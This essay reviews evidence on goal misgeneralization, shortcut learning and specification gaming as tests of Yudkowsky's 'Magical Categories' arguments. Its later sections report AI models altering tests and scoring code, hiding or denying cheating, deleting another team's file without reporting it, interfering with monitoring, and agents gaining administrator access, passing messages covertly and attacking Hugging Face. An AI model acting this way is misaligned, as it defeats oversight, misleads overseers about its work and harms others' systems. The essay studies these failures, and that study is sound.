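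They tested this with 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten pictures that an image model placed nearest and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 million pairs, and the overlap fell from 13.5 per cent with 1,024 pairs to 0.8 per cent. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest match to a car may just be another car, but among millions, the image model finds a car at the same angle while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

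Overlap stayed steady when the lists grew with the collection, so the two kinds of model share broad categories. They arrange the details differently, and lengthening captions beyond 100 to 250 words barely improved the match. Language models match one another much more closely. When Koepke and colleagues gave six of them the same captions, their orderings of items within a category correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

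Researchers disagree about how much convergence the evidence shows:

- Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider and deeper networks can score as more similar by chance alone. They estimated the effect by shuffling which caption went with which picture. After correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85.
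- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself may have removed the overall trend, which leaves the matter open.
- *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more alike before training, with a similarity of 0.864, than after it, with 0.612. Untrained networks have learned no concepts, so a high score can come from shared architecture.

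Language models can also be compared more directly with people. Psychologists had collected 4.7 million judgements from about 12,000 people, each of whom saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave 77 language models a similar task with 128 of the objects, such as "lion" and "banjo". Models further trained to follow instructions matched people better, while size made little difference. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) found that even small language models represent words in a way that closely fits human judgements, but only the largest models gave answers that fit as well.

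Some of this agreement may be shallower than it looks. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms with disguised wording. Most of the models may have learned which words tend to occur together rather than a deeper shared meaning.

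On balance, models trained on human data acquire many human concepts, at least in outline. This counts heavily against treating a trained AI as a random point on Yudkowsky's map of possible minds. It counts less against his argument about unnatural categories, because he expected a learner to get things like lions and banjos right. Experiments on ordinary objects don't test whether a model would draw the boundary of "happy" or "alive" as people would after careful thought.

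### Shared concepts and shared goals

Shared concepts don't guarantee shared goals. As Muehlhauser told Hibbard, a machine can understand what people value without wanting it, just as two chess players share the concept of checkmate but want opposite results.

Shared concepts make a good goal easier to specify. If a model already had a million concepts and one of them was human happiness, picking it out would take only about 20 bits, since 2^20 is slightly over a million, and the designer would no longer have to convey the whole concept through examples. But the model would also have a concept of people *saying* they are happy, and in most training data the two go together. A reward based on what people say could train the AI to pursue either one, even if the AI understood the difference perfectly.

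## Have trained systems learned the wrong category, as the tank story warns?

The story of the Army's tank network is probably a legend, but researchers have since documented trained systems that made the same kind of mistake. In what they call shortcut learning, a system relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. Experiments on classifiers, game-playing agents and current AI models show that a learner can fit all its examples and still learn the wrong category, as *Magical Categories* predicted. They also show that the mistake is often smaller than in the story, and sometimes easy to fix.

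### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia, using chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They then tested it on other patients from those two hospitals and on patients from a network in Indiana. The three sources provided 158,323 X-rays in total.

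The measure was the chance that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The network scored 0.931 on new patients from the NIH and Mount Sinai, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

The two training hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia. About 34 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed signs of the disease, against 1.2 per cent of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at a single X-ray, would give an AUC of 0.861.

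Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to tell the hospitals apart, and it misidentified only 12 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its wards without error. The researchers realised only afterwards that the emergency department's scans were stored with light and dark reversed.

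These results show that the clue was available, but not whether the pneumonia detector used it. To test this, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Result on new patients from both | Result in Indiana |
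|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the networks did on patients from those hospitals and the worse they did in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as evidence of disease. As in the tank story, testing on held-back examples from the same source hid the problem, and here it even gave the highest scores to the networks that did worst in Indiana.

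The failure was milder than the one in the legend, though. The original pneumonia detector still did much better than chance at a hospital system outside its training data, so it had apparently learned to recognise both pneumonia and hospitals.

### A coin at the end of every level

An agent trained by reward can similarly learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran on to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

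"Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, so the agent's inductive bias would determine which goal it learned, however many such levels it trained on. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. It differs from exploiting a badly stated reward because the reward here was correct.

Training gave the agent two different wrong goals, and "go right" describes only one of them. The critic, the part of the agent that estimated how much reward was coming, gave its highest estimates beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But a different part chose the moves, and when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going all 114 times it got that far.

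In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both choices fit the training, so a designer who wanted it to seek lines would have had no warning that it was following colour.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but designers can use this remedy only if they realise beforehand that the coin's position needs to vary. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another solution, in which an agent kept learning in the altered levels, without any information about reward there, and came to pursue the coin correctly.

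*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that nobody designed the training to cause. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training it often had an expert partner that visited them in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

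The agent could observe its own reward, so it always had the information it needed to notice its mistake. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck and lost much less reward. The agent's competence made its wrong goal more harmful, as Yudkowsky had argued about superintelligence.

### Searching for a high score

A molecular smiley face is somewhat different from the hospital and coin examples. Nobody would come across one by accident, and the AI in *Magical Categories* makes it because it scores high. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran a similar search for high scores on a small scale. They started with random images, altered them slightly, kept whichever ones a trained network scored higher for a given category, and repeated this thousands of times.

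The search soon found images that looked nothing like digits but that a network trained to read handwritten digits classified as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool with random-looking static, and its median confidence for those images was about 22 per cent. But when the search used regular patterns instead, the median reached 88 per cent, about the same as for real photographs.

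Many of these patterns contained a fragment of the right object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Repeating such a fragment often raised the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the network was confident about these patterns because a classifier only has to separate its categories from one another, so it divides up the whole space of possible images, including vast regions that contain no photographs. An image can therefore be far from every real baseball and still be deep inside the region for "baseball".

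The obvious remedy is to label the failures, as Hibbard could have labelled molecular smiley faces. Nguyen and colleagues put their fooling images into an extra category and retrained both networks. After each of fifteen rounds, a new search still found images that the digit network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. For the photograph network, one round cut the median confidence in new fooling images from 88 to 12 per cent.

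That success came partly from another shortcut. The researchers gave the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same pattern-drawing method, and it put 45 of them in the category for fooling images. It had learned to detect the drawing method.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A search can also start from an ordinary photograph. Training calculates how to change a network's internal numbers to reduce its error, and much the same calculation shows how to change an image's pixels to increase the error. The resulting image is called an adversarial example. For instance, a network may confidently classify a picture of a dog as a cat after changes too small for people to notice.

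Many researchers had regarded these errors as glitches. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested another explanation with an ingenious experiment:

1. They took a photograph, such as one of a dog.
2. They changed it imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as something else, such as a cat.
3. They labelled the changed photograph "cat", so to a person it looked like a mislabelled dog.
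4. They trained a new network entirely on photographs altered in this way.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

Guessing among ten categories would be right 10 per cent of the time. The new network was right 63.3 per cent of the time when the researchers chose the false labels at random. In a harder version, they changed the labels systematically, for example by labelling every dog as a cat, so that everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7 per cent right, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training.

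The invisible patterns must therefore occur in real photographs of cats and help to identify them. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't favor ears and tails over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see. This supports Yudkowsky's argument better than the tank story does, because nobody had photographed the cats carelessly. Yet the patterns also work on new photographs, unlike the cloudy sky in the story, so a network that relies on them will seem to have learned the right category until someone searches for an exception.

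The explanation doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the invisible patterns are useful, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use them from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes.

### Davis on ironing out the squiggles

Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether better training could remove these errors. Yudkowsky expected networks trained on human labels to keep "weird squiggles" in their boundaries, which a powerful intelligence could find. He thought more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano guessed that a large enough network, with enough data and the right training, would probably be robust.

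In a 2024 essay, *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack M. Davis judged that the evidence had moved somewhat towards Christiano's position. The main technique is adversarial training, in which an attacker searches for the most damaging small change to each training image and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly. After Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a digit network this way, an attacker allowed to make larger changes had to make ones that made sense to people, such as deleting part of a 9 to turn it into a 7 or a 4.

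Davis was more impressed by an experiment on photographs by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They searched for small changes that would fool adversarially trained networks, and found that the same changes altered what people reported seeing when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds. The changes measured at most 30 on a scale where two typical photographs are about 130 apart, and random changes of that size had no effect on people. The networks' boundaries had apparently moved much closer to human ones.

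This is real progress, but it concerns images close to ordinary photographs, and a molecular smiley face is not a slightly altered photograph of a happy person. One commenter pointed out that adversarial training needs a list of the changes an attacker may make, and nobody could write one for a superintelligence that can rearrange matter. The training also needs correct labels for the changed examples. When the changes to a photograph are small, the trainer can assume that a dog is still a dog, but the trainer has no such rule for labeling a new kind of mind or a brain wired for pleasure.

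If small, well-chosen changes can mislead human vision, as the experiment on people suggests, even a recogniser that classified images exactly as people do would share this weakness, and a maximizer could exploit it.

Davis also considered the success of image generators, which include nostrils when they produce faces, a detail that a programmer writing rules by hand might forget. That success makes it less likely that a learned concept will omit something. But Davis warned that a function that is right almost all the time on natural inputs isn't safe as the target of an enormous search. Finding the highest-scoring face is a different task from generating a typical one, and the errors that Nguyen and colleagues found came from searching for high-scoring inputs.

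### What larger models still get wrong

Some of these differences from human vision are smaller in larger networks. Older image networks often relied on texture where people rely on shape. A commenter on Davis's essay quoted results in which a network with about 22 billion parameters went by shape 87 per cent of the time when shape and texture conflicted, compared with 96 per cent for people. The commenter suspected that scale alone had not caused this improvement and that engineers had deliberately worked towards it.

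Other shortcuts have survived in models that handle both pictures and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 such models on 124 misleading associations from realistic images, and even the best models often relied on these associations. Further training on artificial examples helped even with associations the models had not been trained on, so they were learning something more general than a list of exceptions. But the training lowered their overall performance.

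Average accuracy can hide such failures. A model that recognises all 95 cows on grass and none of the 5 on a beach is right 95 per cent of the time. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) therefore compared 194 models by their accuracy on the group each model handled worst, and concluded that scaling alone is not enough to mitigate bias.

Some of the clearest evidence again comes from medicine. *NeuroQA* (2026) reports that Asadi and colleagues found leading models keep 70 to 99 per cent of their accuracy on questions about medical images when the images are missing. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models without images on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them. Most models still scored well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 per cent because it often refused to answer,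 which was the sensible response.

These tests have the same limitation as the example of the network that identified hospitals. They prove that the questions can be answered by shortcuts, perhaps because the wording hints at the answer or because a model has seen it before, but not that a model ignores the picture when it has one. *MedQA-MM* (2026) states the difficulty: "A benchmark records a correct answer, not the route that produced it."

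*ClinEdge* (2026) comes closer to showing that models misuse images. It gave seven leading systems 32 real patient cases, each with a feature known to defeat simple pattern-matching, and physicians graded all 224 answers. The systems tended to stop at the first abnormality in an image and to rely on a misleading medical history over a correct scan. Their wrong answers were fluent and expressed no doubt. The cases were deliberately hard, so the results don't measure how often the systems would fail with ordinary patients, but these errors had clearly not disappeared by October 2026.

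### Wrong goals in newer agents

Language models can misgeneralize a task without any further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of sums with two unknown values, in which it had to ask the user for each value. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering. The model was old and the error harmless, but the cause was the same as in CoinRun, since every example had included an unknown value.

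Training agents for long tasks on people's verdicts may reward work that only looks correct. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many actions before anyone notices. Checking each step of an agent's reasoning may help, but the evidence for that comes mainly from mathematics, where steps are easy to check, and it doesn't show that such checks would catch an agent whose overall goal is wrong.

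*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result, that an agent trained on an evaluator's verdicts can learn to predict those verdicts instead of to be honest, even if every verdict during training was correct. Like Yudkowsky's count of concepts, the theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

Researchers have also tried to prevent the problem without knowing which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests training that concentrates on situations where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. An agent that always runs to the right falls far short on the rare level where the coin is elsewhere, so the method gives such levels more weight. Where training failed to prevent the error, the agents competently pursued the substitute goal. For example, a mouse went to the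 dish instead of the cheese.

### How common is the mistake?

Most of these experiments can't show how common the mistake is, because researchers chose or built the cases to expose it. Shah and colleagues say so about many of their own examples. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more systematic. It trained agents in over 100 ways, tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and fitted a model that predicts an agent's behaviour from its training with good accuracy. If such predictions also worked for much larger systems, designers could learn which goal to expect from a system before relying on it.

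Learners often generalise correctly as well. Zech and colleagues compared a network's results at familiar and unfamiliar hospitals in five cases, and found a significant drop in only three. The network that learned to add from 992 examples also solved problems that were not among them. The tank story illustrates that success on held-back examples from the same source proves little about other sources, but it encourages the mistaken belief that a learner will usually learn only the shortcut when one is available.

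Good average results are less reassuring about the smile-maximizer, which would search for whatever its recogniser scores highest. Recognisers have had mixed results against this kind of deliberate search. Retraining failed completely on digits but helped a good deal on photographs, and adversarial training has made small changes to an image much less likely to fool a recogniser. In all these experiments, people could look at the images the search found and see that they were wrong. They might not be able to spot such errors in the plans of a machine much more intelligent than themselves.

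## Which objections anticipated specification gaming?

In specification gaming, a system scores high on its objective in a way its designers never intended, because the objective leaves out part of what they want. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin failed differently, since it learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Specification gaming happens in most of Yudkowsky's stories, including the one about the burning building, so the record of such cases is a fairly direct test of the essays. But engineers had encountered the problem decades before he wrote them.

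### What counts as specification gaming

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In a boat-racing game, for example, the parts of the definition are:

- an intended goal, which is to finish the race quickly
- a stated objective, which is the number of points the game awards
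- a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in every situation, that scores high on the stated objective and does badly at the intended goal.

Let J(π) be how well a policy π achieves the intended goal on average, and Ĵ(π) its average score on the stated objective. Gaming is possible if the system can switch from π to another policy π′ with

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

The 2022 paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* uses this test and proves that such a switch nearly always exists. If the system can use any policy, including random mixtures, the only safe objectives are those that rank all policies exactly as the intended goal does and those that give every policy the same score, which are useless. Even if racing earned 10 points a minute and hitting targets earned only 2, a boat could score more by racing less. A boat that would otherwise sit idle for ten minutes could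 spend them, plus one minute of its racing time, on targets, losing 10 points and gaining 22. The theorem doesn't estimate how often training finds such a switch.

Whether a surprising solution counts as gaming depends on what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the inventiveness behind gaming also produced Move 37, which astonished Go experts and helped DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's stated objective was to win, which was also what its designers wanted.

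### Cases older than the essays

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Some later programs were given goals that differed from what their designers wanted.

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from around 1980, generated its own rules of thumb and scored each one by the discoveries it had contributed to. One new rule soon reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat eventually worked out that this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. He reported in 1983 that this general kind of trick was hard to prevent. Yudkowsky discussed Eurisko in his 2008 debate with Hanson as an example of a program that improved itself.

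Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of jointed blocks and selected the ones that moved fastest. A tall creature can reach a high speed by falling over, so Sims let each one collapse before he measured its speed. In his 1994 paper, he warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug in the simulated physics.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles near the starting point. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and 40 metres further away during the other half. If each metre of approach earns one point, the agent earns 40 points per lap without ever reaching the goal.

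Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general cure in 1999. The designer gives every position a value Φ, such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds this bonus for each step:

bonus = γΦ(next position) − Φ(present position).

With γ equal to 1, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero, because the bicycle loses on one part of the loop what it gains on another. With γ below 1, the discounted total over an endless ride depends only on the starting position, so the bonuses still don't favour one route over another.

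Before 2008, researchers had noticed specification gaming, warned about it in general terms, and fixed one form of it. The essays added the claims that greater intelligence would make it worse, that no list of fixes would be long enough, and that it would end in catastrophe.

### The boat and the Lego brick

The best-known later case is a boat-racing agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, described in 2016. They had trained it on the game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players. This was much the same mistake as in the bicycle case, made 18 years later with a reward that the game's makers had designed for people.

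In another case, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised that face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick, but they note that a designer can easily forget a condition like this. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes the same difficulty, though the list of conditions for stacking two bricks is short enough to complete.

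By 2020 Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, had collected about 60 such cases from earlier lists and other people's contributions. They involve many kinds of system, but the list doesn't show how common the behavior is because it leaves out agents that behaved as intended.

Krakovna and colleagues also expected the problem to grow. A strong learning algorithm may exploit a slight error in the objective that a weaker one would never discover, so a better algorithm can produce a worse result. Their example of a traffic system that nudges people towards easier destinations to reach has the flaw that made Hibbard give up his proposal. Their post doesn't mention the 2008 essays. It opens with King Midas and credits its cases to the engineers who trained the systems. The field seems to have learned about specification gaming mainly from its own accidents. The missing citation doesn't rule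 out influence, though, and Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind and one of the post's nine authors, had moved in the same circles as Yudkowsky in the 2000s.

### Cheating by models that know the rule

The agent in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a machine that understands what people mean would act. Language models gave researchers a way to study that case.

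METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave recent models tasks in programming and AI research. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that several models got impossibly high scores by altering the tests or scoring code, or by finding the answers used to check their work. OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on a set of harder research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On one of those tasks, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the harder tasks because it could see the whole scoring program.

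After one such run, METR asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it consistently answered that it had done what the user wanted. METR also tried adding instructions to one task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Addition to the task | Cheating plans in 20 runs |
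|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With 20 runs each, a difference of two or three could easily be chance. METR called the effect of telling o3 to behave nearly negligible. People doing METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

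A model can correctly answer a question about right and wrong without having considered that question when it acted. METR therefore wrote a classifier to look for signs of cheating in the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 earlier queries. The flagged reasoning that METR reviewed discussed the exploits, so the model hadn't found them by accident the way the boat had. METR acknowledged that a model might still treat a test as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome.

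This result matches Muehlhauser's point that capability does not imply motivation more closely than any other so far. A faulty objective doesn't fully explain it, because o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests. The model had apparently learned in training that cheating earned reward, and it kept cheating on new tasks, so this is partly a case of goal misgeneralization.

### Does cheating lead to worse behaviour?

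A smile-maximizer would do terrible things to produce smiles, but it would not value cheating for its own sake. A study Anthropic published in November 2025 suggested a different danger. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in the Anthropic study, models that learned to exploit coding tasks in the company's own training environments later behaved badly in unrelated situations. According to Rogero, they deceived, interfered with monitoring and sabotaged safety research drastically more often. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

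The remedy that worked better, "inoculation prompting", is hard to reconcile with the essays. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable. The model still learns to exploit the task, but it picks up much less of the other misbehaviour. An expected utility maximizer that wanted a high score would gain nothing from permission, and permission would not change its other goals. Rogero's explanation is that the model then cheats only when following instructions, so training doesn't strengthen a habit of disobedience. He adds that researchers understand the effect poorly and have found gaps in it.

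Other experiments have found that cheating spreads less to other behaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a large and varied set of coding tasks with loopholes. Both learned to cheat reliably, and GPT-OSS usually used words like "let's cheat" when it did so. They also cheated in similar situations, such as a chess test, but the tendency generalised only partially. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, published in 2026, similarly found that learned exploits transfer to new tasks in "structured but limited ways". Learning to cheat can therefore make a model behave worse in general, but how much worse seems to depend on the training.

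### How often do models cheat in 2026?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports how often the model cheated during training. On a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated and earned a reward for it in about 0.06 per cent of its attempts, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 per cent for earlier Claude models. It tried to cheat far more often than that. On tasks it shared with other recent models, a classifier flagged attempted cheating in 20 per cent of Mythos 5.1's runs and in up to 28 per cent of the other models' runs. The 0.06 per cent figure therefore reflects how well Anthropic had closed the loopholes as well as how the model behaved.

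Training on ordinary computer programs went less well. Some tasks began at a login screen without providing login details, and the reward favoured guessing them. When Anthropic tested the model on new tasks of this kind, it tried to guess in every run. On other unfamiliar computer tasks, it cheated about 15 per cent of the time. An audit found that around half of these training environments either rewarded cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic removed them from future training until it could improve them. Anthropic had checked new environments for loopholes, but the older, less capable models it used couldn't find some of them.

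Outside tests show large differences between companies in how much their agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from 25 scenarios, which the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The instruction presumably didn't mention the other team's file, just as the wish in the burning building didn't mention the family dog.

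| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned a reward in coding training | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.06% |
| Cheating on unfamiliar computer tasks | Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 15% |
| Exceeding the authorised target on a difficult or impossible task | GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards | 48% |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

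The figures for exceeding the authorised target are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The tests measure different things, so rates can only be compared within the same test. A rate also depends heavily on how tempting it is to cheat on the test. Rogero notes that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions.

The frequency of specification gaming also shows no simple trend with ability. Rogero describes two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third in which they cheated less. He is more definite that more capable models cheat in more elaborate ways. Rogero works at Yudkowsky's institute, which has an interest in the conclusion, but he also reports the evidence against a simple trend. That evidence weakens the idea that gaming must become more frequent as intelligence grows, though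 a very capable system could do far more harm with a rare exploit than a weak system could with a common one.

### Early warnings and repairs

The AI in *Magical Categories* seems harmless until it is powerful, but real AI systems have gamed their objectives when they could do very little. The systems controlling the bicycle, the boat and the robot arm all did this, and anyone watching could see it. METR considered the cheating it found in 2025 fairly harmless, because the models described their methods openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

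Engineers have also reduced the problem. A summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, *Reward Hacking*, gives rates for coding problems that have no honest solution. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 per cent of them, and on 37.5 per cent when told not to. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, the same instruction cut the rate from 37.5 to 20 per cent. An instruction that had almost no effect on o3 had become moderately useful within a year, at least on this test. The essays do not discuss such gradual improvement because they concern a machine that nobody can retrain once its goal turns out to be wrong.

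The early warnings seem to be getting less reliable, though. METR had cautioned that punishing visible cheating could teach models to hide it, and preferred to repair the faulty scoring program. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported its tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) says that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. By contrast, o3 had given ten frank answers.

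The most serious known case occurred the same month. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to find the answers to tests they had been given. According to Rogero, models in training had earlier exploited an internal OpenAI system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another, and later they had administrator access. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed. The company removed their access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet and began the attacks.

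This resembles Yudkowsky's account of a wish with one exception after another, because closing one route led the models to the next. Unlike anything in the essays, it was also visible and people stopped it. But after incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not alerted it to misalignment of that severity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

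### Pattern, mechanism, scale and outcome

The essays described the pattern of specification gaming well. Systems do find high-scoring solutions that their designers would have rejected, and understanding the designers' intent better doesn't reliably prevent this. The essays could still be wrong about why it happens, how much it happens or how it ends.

The essays were less accurate about the mechanism. Yudkowsky usually imagined a maximizer choosing among plans, but the boat only repeated whatever had earned points in training. Language models are closer to his picture, since they can reason about how to fool a test. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research in which o3 had to choose between what people wanted and what the grading program rewarded. It strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and increasingly so as training went on. Still, a model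 that behaves better when it is allowed to cheat does not much resemble a smile-maximizer.

Specification gaming has so far occurred on a much smaller scale than the galaxy-wide failures described in the essays. Most cases affected only a simulation or a test score, though the attack on Hugging Face reached other people's computers. No case has ended in an irreversible catastrophe, which counts against the expectation that early failures would already be uncorrectable. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because none of these systems could have stopped people from permanently switching it off.

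The table rates each of the six objections by how well later experiments match it. A strong match means the objection described the observed failure and its main cause, even if the scale and outcome differed.

| Objection | What it predicted | Closest result | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples do not determine the concept | A system can fit all its training examples and still learn the wrong category | The pneumonia detector and the CoinRun agent learned misleading clues. o3 cheated on tests that gave it no reward. | Partial. It describes goal misgeneralization better than specification gaming. |
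| Intelligence does not repair a bad goal | A machine can know what its makers meant and do something else | METR found that o3 cheated and then answered "no" when asked whether it had followed the user's intention | Strong for the pattern. The model's motives were less fixed than those of a maximizer. |
| Exceptions do not make a simple goal safe | Forbidding one bad solution leads to the next | The Lego arm needed extra conditions. OpenAI's agents found new routes after repairs, as Rogero describes. | Strong for the pattern, partial for the claim that repairs are futile, since they have lowered the rates |
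| Happiness is the wrong sole goal | Even perfect success at maximizing happiness would be bad | None, because the dispute is about ethics | Absent |
| People forecast optimizers badly | Designers overlook solutions they would dislike | Sims, Lenat and the boat's trainers met surprises. Anthropic missed loopholes in its own training environments. | Partial. The surprise is well documented, but Anthropic blamed weak testing, and nobody has shown that wishful thinking was the cause. |
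| The space of possible minds is vast | An AI's motives could be utterly unlike a human's | Language models cheat by looking up answers and altering marks, much as a student might | Absent. The cheating is recognisably human. |

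## Does learning from human feedback revive the smiles proposal?

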